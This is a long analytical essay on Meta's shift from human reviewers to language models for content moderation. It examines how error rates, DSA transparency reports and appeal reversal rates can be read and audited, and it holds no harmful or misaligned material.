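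The error rate can fall by more than the number of errors if the model removes more posts than the reviewers did. Suppose reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10 percent. A model that removes 1,875 posts with an error rate of 4 percent wrongly removes 75. The error rate has fallen by 60 percent, but the number of wrongly removed posts has fallen by 25 percent. The model would still be better on both measures, and it would correctly remove 1,800 posts rather than 900. If the test was fair, it would be hard to defend keeping human review for this rule.

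Some of Meta's other results come from tasks that people were never likely to do well. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, and no review team had caught any of them. Another detected that an account had been hijacked because someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile, which are all innocent-looking actions on their own. A third flagged a website posing as a sporting goods shop because it combined a real logo with a suspicious address and improbably low prices. After wider testing, it reduced views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations by 7 percent. These tasks suit a system that can combine many signals across a very large number of accounts. Success at them is poor evidence of how well AI judges satire, bullying or political speech, where the difficulty is working out what a remark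 means to the people involved.

Meta also reports that users complained over 80 percent less about impersonation of the most frequently impersonated celebrities. This is useful evidence because it comes from users rather than from a test that Meta marked itself. But it doesn't show how often the system removes legitimate accounts, since a system that also deleted fan pages and parodies would reduce these complaints just as much.

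Meta's figures show an improvement of 60 percent for one rule but only 13 percent overall. If Meta calculated both in the same way, the improvement under some other rules must be smaller than 13 percent, and under a few the models could be worse than people. Meta's stated policy is to switch only when a system has beaten the existing one "in all of our tests", which should prevent it from adopting models that do worse than people under any rule, if it tests each rule separately and follows the policy. It has not published results for each rule.

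### Who decides what counts as an error?

Meta counts its AI's mistakes by comparing the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is sensible because specialists with more time will usually be right more often than an ordinary reviewer with a full queue. However, the test counts any disagreement with these specialists as an error, so it cannot detect the specialists' own mistakes.

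That matters more because Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals, according to heise online. A common joke in some dialect might sound like a threat to outsiders, including both the specialists and the reviewers whose decisions went into the training data. If the model removed 100 such jokes in a test, the specialists would agree and it would score no errors. A reviewer who grew up with the dialect would leave all 100 up and score 100 errors, so the test would wrongly rank the model higher. Having people who know the dialect set the right answers would solve the problem, but a company that is letting go of reviewers in many countries may find such people harder to find.

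Sample size limits what Meta can know about particular languages. If reviewers err in 5 percent of decisions, a model that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes errs in 4.35 percent. A tester who takes separate random samples needs about 16,500 decisions by people and as many by the model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the conventional level of significance, though fewer may be enough if both judge the same posts. With 500 posts in one language, people would be expected to make 25 errors and the model about 22, and chance could easily reverse that order. Meta may therefore have strong evidence of a 13 percent gain overall without knowing how large the gain is in Tamil or Amharic.

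Meta says the new systems work in the languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. This could be the greatest benefit of the change. For someone whose language Meta did not cover, the alternative to a language model was probably a worse classifier or no review at all. But coverage means only that the system can process a language, not that it does so well. Where Meta had no reviewers, it had no human performance to compare with the model's, and it would have to find qualified speakers before it could test the model.

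It is also unclear which model produced the results. The Financial Times reported in June that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. The Decoder dates the tests behind the 13 percent figure to March or later. Meta was still quoting the same two percentages in November, so either the new model matched the old one to the percentage point or the figures predate the switch. A new model can make mistakes on different posts even if the total number of mistakes stays the same, so each new model would need its own comparison with reviewers.

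Meta designed these tests, supplied the correct answers and chose which results to announce. None of this is improper, and no outsider has the data to do the same work. But Meta could let outsiders check its work, as it did in 2019 when an advisory group examined its accuracy audits. Wallace reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October 2026 that platforms had disclosed little about how such systems work or how they test them. The institute called relying on them as the main form of oversight during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

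### One error in the count, and its consequences

A simple count gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose reviewers make 100 errors, including five missed death threats, and a model makes 87, including ten missed death threats. The model makes 13 percent fewer mistakes but is arguably more dangerous. The opposite could equally be true, since a company may tune its model to be most careful where errors do the most harm. Meta's average does not distinguish between these two cases.

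Wrongful removals vary just as much. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action that encouraged early voting. Administrators could not get back in for several hours. In an error count this is one mistake, the same as removing a holiday photo that nobody was looking at. According to Wallace, Meta first blamed an abnormal volume of posts, shares and comments. A day later it said that its network security systems had detected a tool built on Anthropic's AI model Claude reading profiles and posts. If the second explanation is right, a security system caused the mistake, so it is not evidence about the language models that replaced reviewers.

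Meta itself treats some errors as too serious to leave to software. In the same month, Brazil's electoral court ordered it to treat the two presidential candidates equally, after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused it of restricting his accounts. Meta listed 17 measures in its reply, one of which was that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta would have little reason to offer this if it thought its software more reliable than people in every respect. It probably considers the software good enough for most accounts but wants a person to look when an error could affect an election.

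### How a lower average can hide a worse distribution

The most serious gap in Meta's figures is that they don't show which users the remaining errors affect. Suppose 40,000 of 1,000,000 decisions are about posts by one group of users, perhaps speakers of a minority dialect. If people err in 5 percent of all decisions and their errors fall evenly, they make 2,000 errors on that group's posts. If a model errs in only 4 percent but half of its errors fall on that group, it makes 20,000.

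| | Errors by reviewers | Errors by the model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 decisions | 50,000 (5%) | 40,000 (4%) |
| The group's 40,000 posts | 2,000 (5%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| Everyone else's 960,000 posts | 48,000 (5%) | 20,000 (2.1%) |

The company can truthfully report that mistakes have fallen by a fifth. For most users, they have fallen by 58 percent. But the group now faces ten times as many errors as before, and a decision about one of its posts is no more reliable than a coin toss. The group's complaints will be easy to dismiss because most users' experience will match the company's figures.

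Such a pattern is easy to find once someone checks the right group. In 40 randomly chosen posts by the group, a checker would expect two errors from reviewers and 20 from the model. Even if the group's error rate only doubled, from 5 to 10 percent, the difference would usually show up in samples of about 430 decisions each. Meta could therefore publish enough to rule out the worst disparities between languages with far less testing than it needs to establish its 13 percent average. It is harder to know which groups to check. A checker can compare languages because the platform records them, but the affected group might be people who joke about their own illness or activists who quote the abuse they receive, and no database identifies those groups.

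The example is deliberately extreme, and its assumption about people is generous, because human errors do not fall evenly either. APC argues that cuts to Meta's integrity teams will hit users in South Asia and elsewhere in the Global South hardest, but it also acknowledges that these teams were chronically understaffed, applied the rules inconsistently and answered appeals slowly. Its main evidence for the effect of such cuts comes from X, where the use of slurs against gay men rose by 58 percent and of slurs against transgender people by 62 percent after Elon Musk took over in 2022 and cut much of the safety staff. Musk also reinstated banned accounts and changed the company's attitude to moderation, so the figures do not show how much of the rise came from the staff cuts. The leaked finding that Meta's algorithms had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time dates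 from when the company still had its large review workforce. A language model that handles Arabic better than those algorithms did could spread errors more fairly.

Nobody outside Meta can currently say which way the distribution has moved. What employees told the Guardian about languages other than English fits the pattern in the table and is compatible with Meta's average, so both sides may be right. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24. The 2026 figure is roughly six times the average for a half-year in 2025. But the group can count only the cases it learns about, and its total will grow as more people hear of the group. The count also doesn't measure how many accounts Meta acted on overall or how many takedowns were mistaken.

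In Brazil, the dispute was explicitly about how errors were distributed among candidates. Meta attributed the restrictions on Lula's accounts to technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors had varied by candidate, which undermined that explanation. Such variation doesn't necessarily rule out a technical fault, because a fault with no political motive can still affect one side more, for instance if one campaign posts more often or its supporters use phrases that the software misclassifies. The effect on the candidate is much the same either way, and a company that publishes only average error rates has little evidence to counter a suspicion of bias.

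### The same mistake many times over

A model also tends to repeat its errors, so they are more concentrated. Suppose 10,000 people post a harmless slang phrase, and each post goes to a different reviewer with a 5 percent chance of misreading it. The reviewers remove about 500 posts. If all 500 users appeal to a second reviewer who is equally fallible but decides independently, about 25 posts stay down. A model that misclassifies the phrase will probably do so nearly every time and remove close to 10,000 posts. An appeal to the same model with the same instructions is likely to fail too. Even if people decide the appeals, they can restore posts only for users who appeal.

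Reviewers are less independent than this arithmetic assumes. They share training and written rules, so a badly worded rule will mislead thousands of them in the same way. But their backgrounds differ, so somebody in a large workforce is likely to know the phrase. That person's disagreement with colleagues signals that something is wrong. A single model deciding every case produces no such disagreement, and people can mistake its consistency for accuracy.

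Repetition also has a considerable advantage. Once somebody has identified the fault, engineers can correct the model's instructions, stop the error everywhere at once and restore all 10,000 posts, including those from users who never complained. No manager can do that with 500 unrelated lapses by 500 tired reviewers. Meta says it monitors every model continuously after deployment and that teams review trends to catch problems early. If that works, a model may make more errors than reviewers for a few days but far fewer over a year.

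That benefit disappears if nobody who can change the system hears about the fault. One Meta employee told the Guardian that they had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, then learned that the company had disbanded those teams.

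## What can published accuracy figures show?

Meta chose which of its test results to announce, but platforms have less choice under the EU's DSA, which requires them to contribute to two public records of their moderation. The more detailed record is a database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. For each moderation action, the platform must give the user a statement of reasons and send an anonymised copy to the database. The statement names the rule or law that the platform applied and indicates whether software found the post and whether software made the decision.

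The other record is the transparency report, which gives totals. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU publish one every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that formats used to vary widely. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires one template for all reports covering July 2025 onward. Platforms must state the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals, break the figures down by the EU's 24 official languages and describe how they calculated them. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post alone.

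Platforms published the first reports in this format in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight platforms with all 630 million statements those platforms filed for the same six months. The accuracy, precision and recall below are the platforms' own overall figures. The last column is calculated from the other three, as explained later.

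| Platform, July to December 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
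| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

### Near-perfect accuracy with half the violations missed

Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 for software that, by the company's own figures, caught only 52 percent of violations. Both figures can be correct because violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. With Facebook's recall and precision, the software would remove 520 of them along with about 22 innocent posts, and it would miss 480. Those 502 errors give an accuracy of 99.95 percent, which rounds to 1.00. Software that never removed anything would make 1,000 errors and reach 99.9 percent, which also rounds to 1.00.

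Accuracy is therefore close to useless for judging how a platform handles ordinary posts. Recall is more informative, and 0.52 is low for a company that is replacing reviewers. The figure covers only automated enforcement, so users and reviewers may catch some of the 48 percent of violating posts that automation misses. As reviewers leave, the posts they would have caught will stay up unless something else, possibly Meta's language models, finds them.

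YouTube's reported recall of 0.0015 is hard to believe, because it would mean that the company's software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. YouTube reported almost 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative. If software correctly took half of those actions, a recall of 0.0015 would mean there were 10 billion violations in six months, or about 20 for every YouTube user in the EU. The company probably calculated recall differently, perhaps by counting only a narrow group of removals. It reported a recall of almost 1 for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable.

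### Which posts did the platforms measure?

If a platform measures accuracy, precision and recall on the same posts, using the usual definitions, the three figures together imply how common violations were among those posts. TikTok's precision and recall imply about 8.5 errors for every 100 violations, while its accuracy implies 8.2 errors for every 100 items measured. Both can be true only if about 96 of every 100 items were violations. Violations are clearly less common than that across TikTok as a whole, so the company probably measured videos that its software had already flagged or removed. The same calculation gives a violation rate of less than 1 percent for Facebook, which must have included a large number of ordinary posts.

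The difference matters most for recall, because violations that the software never flagged are not counted. TikTok's recall may look better than Facebook's mainly because Facebook used a harder test, and ranking the platforms by this table might penalise Facebook for measuring more honestly. Snapchat's figures are inconsistent with one another, because together they would require about 145 violations in every 100 items. Snapchat may have averaged several systems or used a different sample for each figure.

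The template calls for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the violations that software left up. Among removed posts alone, recall would always be 100 percent and accuracy would equal precision. Each platform therefore has to choose a wider set of posts, and the regulation does not specify which.

Accuracy figures for each language could show whether errors affect some users more than others, which Meta's averages cannot show. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of posts. Even a complete set would leave out Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak but which are not official languages.

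The template also makes figures on human reviewers' accuracy optional, so a platform can comply fully without publishing anything that would let outsiders compare its software with the reviewers it replaces.

### What the law means by accuracy

The DSA requires "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation but does not define accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) argues that the text permits three bases for an accuracy figure: complaint outcomes, a fresh review of sampled decisions, or a description in words. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison work at Meta, but their paper is purely theoretical and does not assess any company. The basis determines what evidence, if any, could prove the figure wrong.

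A platform that measures accuracy by complaint outcomes counts every removal as correct unless it later reverses the decision. Suppose it makes 1,000,000 removals, of which 100,000 are wrong, and reverses 15,000 after complaints. It can report an accuracy of 98.5 percent. If it then makes complaining harder and reverses only 5,000, its reported accuracy rises to 99.5 percent, even though it makes just as many mistakes. The complaint record can't provide an independent check on this figure because the platform used that record to calculate it.

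If people instead re-examine a random sample of the removals, they should find about 10 percent of them wrong, whether or not the affected users complained. Other evidence, such as a high number of successful appeals, can then contradict the estimate, which is not possible when accuracy is described only in words. This method costs more and works poorly for small languages and rarely used rules, which provide few cases to sample. The people who check the sample may also misapply a rule in the same way as the software.

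Platforms already used different measures before the template. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) notes that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 percent, while TikTok reported a "specific accuracy" of 98.6 percent. Instagram's label suggests that its figure comes from appeals. The figure could be a share of all automated removals or only of those that users appealed, and these would be very different error rates.

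The template now requires platforms to describe their method, which Agarwal and colleagues welcome because readers can see what kind of evidence supports a number. However, no rule requires platforms to commit to an error rate in advance. Facebook broke no commitment by reporting a recall of 0.52, because it had never been required to set a target.

Even with a sound method, an accuracy figure depends on which removals a platform includes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of its removals worldwide at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's EU figures for the second half of that year were 96 percent for Facebook and 97 percent for Instagram. For Instagram, the worldwide figure implies up to 13 wrongful removals in every hundred, and the EU figure implies three. Both sets of figures may be right, since the EU report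 covers automated enforcement in Europe and the other covers all removals everywhere. But a reader who saw only the EU report would get a much better impression of Instagram's accuracy.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives more recent worldwide averages for precision, around 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram at the end of June 2026. It also reports that adult nudity made up 0.07 to 0.08 percent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10 to 0.11 percent in late 2025, and attributes the fall to language models. Together, these figures are arguably better evidence for Meta's models than its claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes. If Meta had merely lowered the threshold for removing nudity, users would have seen less of it, but precision would probably have fallen. The evidence is still limited, because the precision figures average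 over every rule and the prevalence of most other violations hardly changed.

### Two records of the same actions

A platform's statements and its report should describe the same actions. The table below gives Trujillo and colleagues' count of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules.

| Platform, July to December 2025 | Statements in the database | Actions in the report |
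|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Inconsistent labels cannot explain the widest gaps. Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements of any kind and LinkedIn 0.18 million, far fewer than the actions in their reports. X filed about 220,000 statements, all concerning illegal content, and none for its nearly 21 million actions under its own rules. The affected users may still have received reasons, since a platform can notify a user without filing the copy, but nobody can check this from the database. The DSA requires platforms to file "without undue delay", but X's statements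 arrived a median of 31 days after the decision and TikTok's 18 days.

Sekwenz and colleagues treat such gaps much as a financial auditor would, as a sign that something needs investigation. They ask whether a report adds up internally, whether it agrees with other records and whether it is comparable with earlier reports. Instagram's first four DSA reports, all from before the template, had problems on each count:

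- In the first report, the listed categories accounted for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals.
- The third report gave 18.0 million account terminations, while the database contained 12.6 million. In the fourth, the gap ran the other way, with 18.5 million in the report and 23.7 million in the database.
- Removals fell by 91 percent between the first report and the fourth, and Instagram did not explain why.

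Spam accounts for most of the fall in removals after the second report, so the total is poor evidence that Instagram had largely stopped moderating other posts. But hate speech removals also halved between the third and fourth reports, and readers cannot tell whether users posted less of it, Instagram changed its rules, or its software missed more.

Some of the causes are probably mundane. Instagram acknowledged in its risk assessment that it generated some of its database entries afterwards from logs, rather than directly from the moderation process. Auditors Ernst & Young found that it had no fully standard procedure for reconciling the two records. Figures reported under the new template can also fail basic checks. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents and 8.5 million businesses.

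### Did software or a person decide?

The most serious contradictions concern automation. TikTok marked 91 percent of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although both reported extensive automated moderation. Pinterest marked 99 percent of its decisions as partly automated, but its report shows very high levels of full automation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) had already described the mismatch at Facebook, Instagram and X, so the problem existed before the template was introduced and has continued since.

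Unclear definitions may be partly responsible. The database distinguishes between fully automated, partly automated and manual decisions, while the template has fields only for measures that software took alone and measures that involved no automation. If software removes a copy of a video that a reviewer banned last week, a platform could call the removal fully automated because nobody looked at the copy, or partly automated because a person made the original judgment. Meta may be reasoning similarly. YouTube's two records of its advertising enforcement agree on the number of actions to within 2 percent but differ widely on how many were automated. YouTube probably labelled the same actions differently in each record, since missing statements cannot explain that difference.

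X is harder to excuse. It marked almost all its statements as manual, yet it acted on nearly all the posts concerned on the day they appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. A modest team could handle the volume, since 220,000 statements in six months is about 1,200 a day, but somebody would also have had to notice and report almost every one of those posts within hours.

These labels affect whether the affected person gets a true reason, because the DSA requires the statement of reasons to disclose any use of automation. A user who knows that software acted alone can point out what it may have missed, such as the source of a quotation, and ask for a person to look. If Facebook's notices match its statements in the database, Facebook never tells users that software acted alone, even when it did. On X, users may believe that a person reviewed their post when nobody did.

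Trujillo and colleagues cannot establish which record is right. The statements could be correct, in which case users received true reasons but the totals in the public reports exaggerate automation. Until someone settles this, researchers cannot use the database to test whether automated decisions are wrong more often than manual ones.

### Why flawed records are still useful

Outsiders know about these contradictions only because the DSA required both records. No other public record documents individual moderation decisions on this scale, and the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* describes the database as "first-of-its-kind". In 2020, outsiders trying to understand the loss of reviewers had to rely mainly on totals that each company chose to publish, and had no list of individual actions to check them against. Platforms also used to publish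 many of their DSA figures in PDFs and charts, which made the data hard to extract. The common format let Trujillo and colleagues check eight platforms with a program, after correcting formatting errors. Facebook would probably not have chosen to publicize a recall of 0.52.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software validate every report before publication and that the Commission define full and partial automation more clearly. Validation would catch missing fields and wrong language codes, but a false figure in the correct format would pass. Tessa and colleagues propose a stronger check, comparing the statements with the platform's internal data on the same posts. The DSA lets regulators and approved researchers request such data. The comparison could show which record is right and whether a platform has left actions out of both.

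The European Commission has opened formal proceedings against X, TikTok and Meta over various DSA duties. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, its investigations had revealed no specific infringement of the articles on statements of reasons and transparency reports by July 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) described the first reports in the new format as helping regulators and civil society hold platforms accountable.

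LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, X and YouTube's owner, Google, published their next reports in August 2026. Platforms must now report on January to June 2026, when Meta was handing more review to language models. A rise in Facebook's recall from 0.52 would be public evidence that Meta's software now catches more violations, if Meta measures the same kinds of posts in the same way as before. Recall could rise just as much without any improvement in the software if Meta measures mostly flagged posts instead.

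## What do appeals reveal about wrongful decisions?

Appeals are one of the few kinds of evidence about wrongful removals that platforms do not fully control, because users choose which decisions to contest. When platforms measure their own accuracy, they choose which posts to test. The DSA lets people in the EU complain to a platform about its decisions for free. They contested 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

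The share was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the reports of the largest services, which decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1 percent. The total excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes. The services differ widely, as this selection shows.

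| Service, July to December 2025 | Complaints | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.51 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.43 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% |

The appeal figures do not establish that YouTube is wrong about a tenth of the time or that the clothing retailer SHEIN is almost always wrong.

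### A rate that fell from 56 to 10 percent in six months

In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after complaints and upheld 193,764, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). That is a reversal rate of 56 percent. Most of the reversals lifted restrictions on what creators could earn from their videos. The reversal rate fell to 9.6 percent in the next half-year.

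A change in counting explains the fall better than a large gain in YouTube's accuracy or much stricter handling of appeals. The earlier figures leave out advertisements, which Google listed separately. With advertisements, YouTube received 2.2 million complaints in the first half of the year and reversed about 867,000 decisions, 40 percent of those it reconsidered. Maynard's 7.0 million complaints for the second half probably include advertisements too, and a rate of 9.6 percent would make about 670,000 reversals. On these figures, complaints more than tripled while reversals fell by less than a quarter. The new reporting template took effect between the two periods and may have changed what YouTube counts as a complaint.

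YouTube's suspension figures support the same interpretation. Google wrote in the earlier report that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain, but Maynard's data for the next six months include 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube for "manifestly unfounded complaints". YouTube probably began to report something else under this heading, although it may have introduced a restriction on a very large scale. The figure could include appeals over advertisements that YouTube declines to process, which Google had previously put in a separate table. If YouTube also counts those appeals as rejected complaints, they would lower its reversal rate without any change in how it treats an ordinary appeal.

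### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Even with consistent counting, the reversal rate can be very different from the error rate. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 36 percent of the decisions about advertisements that it reconsidered after complaints. Its reported precision for advertisements in the following half-year implies that under 4 percent of automated removals were wrong. Across all of Google's advertising in the EU, human review overturned 0.17 percent of fully automated decisions. Of these three figures, only the one based on precision is an estimate of YouTube's error rate. The 36 percent covers only decisions that advertisers complained about, and the 0.17 percent excludes mistakes that nobody found.

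Few people appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the decisions nobody appealed. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints, and Trujillo and colleagues found 258.7 million actions in its report for the same period, or about six complaints per hundred actions. At Google Shopping, users appealed fewer than 0.07 percent of automated actions. Google reversed its decision in 71 percent of the appeals it closed, and those reversals came to less than 0.05 percent of all its actions. These figures alone are consistent with a true error rate of either 0.05 percent or 50 percent.

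The people who appeal also differ from those who don't. A spammer who loses one of a thousand accounts will probably open another rather than appeal, while a shopkeeper whose listing disappears has good reason to object. If people mostly appeal when they think they are right, the reversal rate will exceed the error rate. But some people with good cases never appeal because they don't know that they can, don't write the language well or don't expect anyone to read their appeal. Others know they broke the rules and appeal anyway, since they lose nothing by trying. The appeals alone do not show which of these groups is larger.

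The reversal rate also depends on the platform's standard for reversing decisions. A marketplace might restore a product whenever there is doubt, because one wrongly restored handbag does little harm. It would then have a high reversal rate even if most of its removals were reasonable. By contrast, Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals against decisions about users' reports. Automattic, the company behind Tumblr and WordPress.com, approved none and classed 159 as invalid. That reversal rate of zero is hardly evidence that the company handled every report correctly. A platform's refusal also does not settle who was right. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

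### The smallest possible number of wrongful removals

Agarwal and colleagues give up on estimating how many removals were wrong and ask how few could have been. Let D be the number of automated removals in some group, such as all removals for hate speech in German in one month. Let F be the unknown number of those removals that were wrong, and R the number that the platform reversed after appeals. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, the reversed removals are a part of the wrongful ones:

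R ≤ F

So the share of removals that were wrong, F/D, is at least R/D, no matter who appeals. If a thousand users win their appeals, the platform made at least a thousand mistakes. When few users appeal, the true share may be much higher than R/D.

Some reversals do not correct a real mistake. A tired reviewer may restore a post that did break the rules, or the platform may change the rule between the removal and the appeal. Agarwal and colleagues write ε for the share of such reversals, which gives:

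F/D ≥ (1 − ε)R/D

In their example, a platform declares that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong. It then makes 1,000,000 removals, so its limit allows 30,000 mistakes, but it reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If all the reversals are genuine, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong, and the platform missed its target. The platform could reply that a share ε of the reversals were not genuine. It could have met its target only if (1 − ε) × 47,000 is 30,000 or less, which requires ε to be at least 36.2 percent. The platform would have to argue that it was wrong to grant more than a third of the appeals it granted. For D removals, R reversals and a declared limit b on the share of wrongful removals, the break-even value of ε is 1 − bD/R.

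A missed target can become clear before all appeals are decided. The platform in the example has missed its target once it has reversed more than 30,000 removals, which happens after about 64 percent of the eventual reversals. If it were heading for 150,000 reversals, it would pass that threshold after 20 percent. Users in the EU have six months to complain, but a bad system could become apparent within weeks.

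The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal in R belongs to a different removal in D. A platform must follow one group of removals over time, and cannot simply divide this month's reversals by this month's removals.
- The person or system deciding the appeal applied the same rule, with the same strictness, to the same evidence.
- Apart from the share ε, each reversal identifies a removal that was wrong under the platform's own rules.
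- To show that a platform missed a target, the platform must have set the target for that group of removals before seeing the results.

Agarwal and colleagues count an overturned decision as a mistake only if the second decision rested on the same evidence as the first. Suppose software removes a video containing a slur, and the uploader wins her appeal by explaining that the video quotes abuse she received. Under their definition, the removal was not a mistake, because her explanation was new information. That is reasonable for judging whether the software applied the rules correctly to the information it had. But the video never broke the rules, so a count of people wrongly treated should include her, and ε should be smaller for that count.

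Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process does not let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denies breaching the law. If the Commission is right, Meta's reversals are unusually likely to be based on the same evidence as the original decisions, but only because even users with good explanations cannot submit them.

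Ordinary record-keeping can also make the count wrong. In June 2020, Google corrected YouTube's figures for the end of 2019 because it had reported some videos as reinstated when they were not, possibly because a second enforcement action still applied to them. Agarwal and colleagues similarly warn that if engineers withdraw a faulty classifier and restore everything it removed, those posts may end up in the same table as successful appeals. They want the platform to trace each reversal to a removal in the group before anyone accuses it of missing its target.

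### YouTube in 2020 and TikTok in 2025

Neither of these platforms had declared a target for wrongful removals, but outsiders can calculate a rough minimum rate from reinstatements. YouTube made 11.4 million removals and 161,000 reinstatements in the second quarter of 2020, which gives a minimum of 1.4 percent if the reinstatements corrected real errors. The same calculation gives 0.7 percent for the first quarter.

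Half of all appeals succeeded that spring. If every removal that nobody appealed was correct, YouTube wrongly removed 161,000 videos. If those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly removed about 5.7 million. The lower figure is implausible because YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy, and almost every wronged creator would have had to appeal. The higher figure is doubtful too, because people with weak cases have less reason to appeal.

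The 1.4 percent is approximate because YouTube had removed some of the reinstated videos in an earlier quarter. If it removed 41,000 of them before the spring, as many as it reinstated in the whole previous quarter, the floor would be about 1.1 percent. But YouTube will also have reinstated some of the spring's removals in the summer, and counting those would raise the floor.

In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 percent of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times. That puts a floor of 2.75 percent on the error rate across its 258.7 million actions. Yet TikTok said that "97.6% of automated enforcement decisions" proved correct, as quoted in Social Media Today (2026), which implies an error rate of only 2.4 percent. Taken literally, these figures mean that TikTok reversed more decisions on appeal than it got wrong.

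The 97.6 percent figure could still be correct. The contradiction disappears if about 13 percent of the reversals were not genuine corrections of those actions, which could easily be the case. Some complaints may have come from people whose reports TikTok had rejected, and some reversals may concern decisions by human moderators, which the figure does not cover. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely explanation for a conflict of this kind.

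The two figures may also be so close because they come from much the same record. TikTok said in its *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) that it judged its automated moderation by the outcomes of users' appeals. If it still does, the share of actions that were actually correct could be much lower.

If TikTok's figure had come from a fresh review of sampled removals, a conflict with the reversal rate would be a better test of the sample than of the moderation. Suppose a platform reviews a sample and concludes that at most 3 percent of its removals were wrong. If properly matched reversals then come to 4 percent, either the sample or the reviewers' judgments must be flawed, since there can't be more reversals than mistakes. But if the software later gets worse, a sound sample will reflect that, and the 3 percent estimate will rise along with the reversals. Agarwal and colleagues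 therefore reject this comparison as an alarm for falling quality, although they initially built it themselves. They prefer to compare reversals with a fixed target, which doesn't change when the software gets worse.

### A ceiling on recall

Users' reports can do for missed violations what appeals do for wrongful removals. Let C be the number of posts that the platform first left up and then removed after a user reported them, under the same rule and on the same evidence. Each is a violation that the platform missed, apart from a share δ that it should not have removed. The total number of missed violations is then at least (1 − δ)C. If T is the number of correct removals, recall cannot exceed this ceiling:

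Recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ)C)

The platform doesn't know the exact number of correct removals (T), but T cannot exceed the total number of removals. With 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed reports, and assuming the reports were all right, recall is at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.7 percent. If the platform also reversed 47,000 of its removals, T is at most 953,000 and recall is at most 87.2 percent. A claim to catch 95 percent of violations would be false in both cases. In general, that claim is false once confirmed reports exceed about 5.3 percent of removals.

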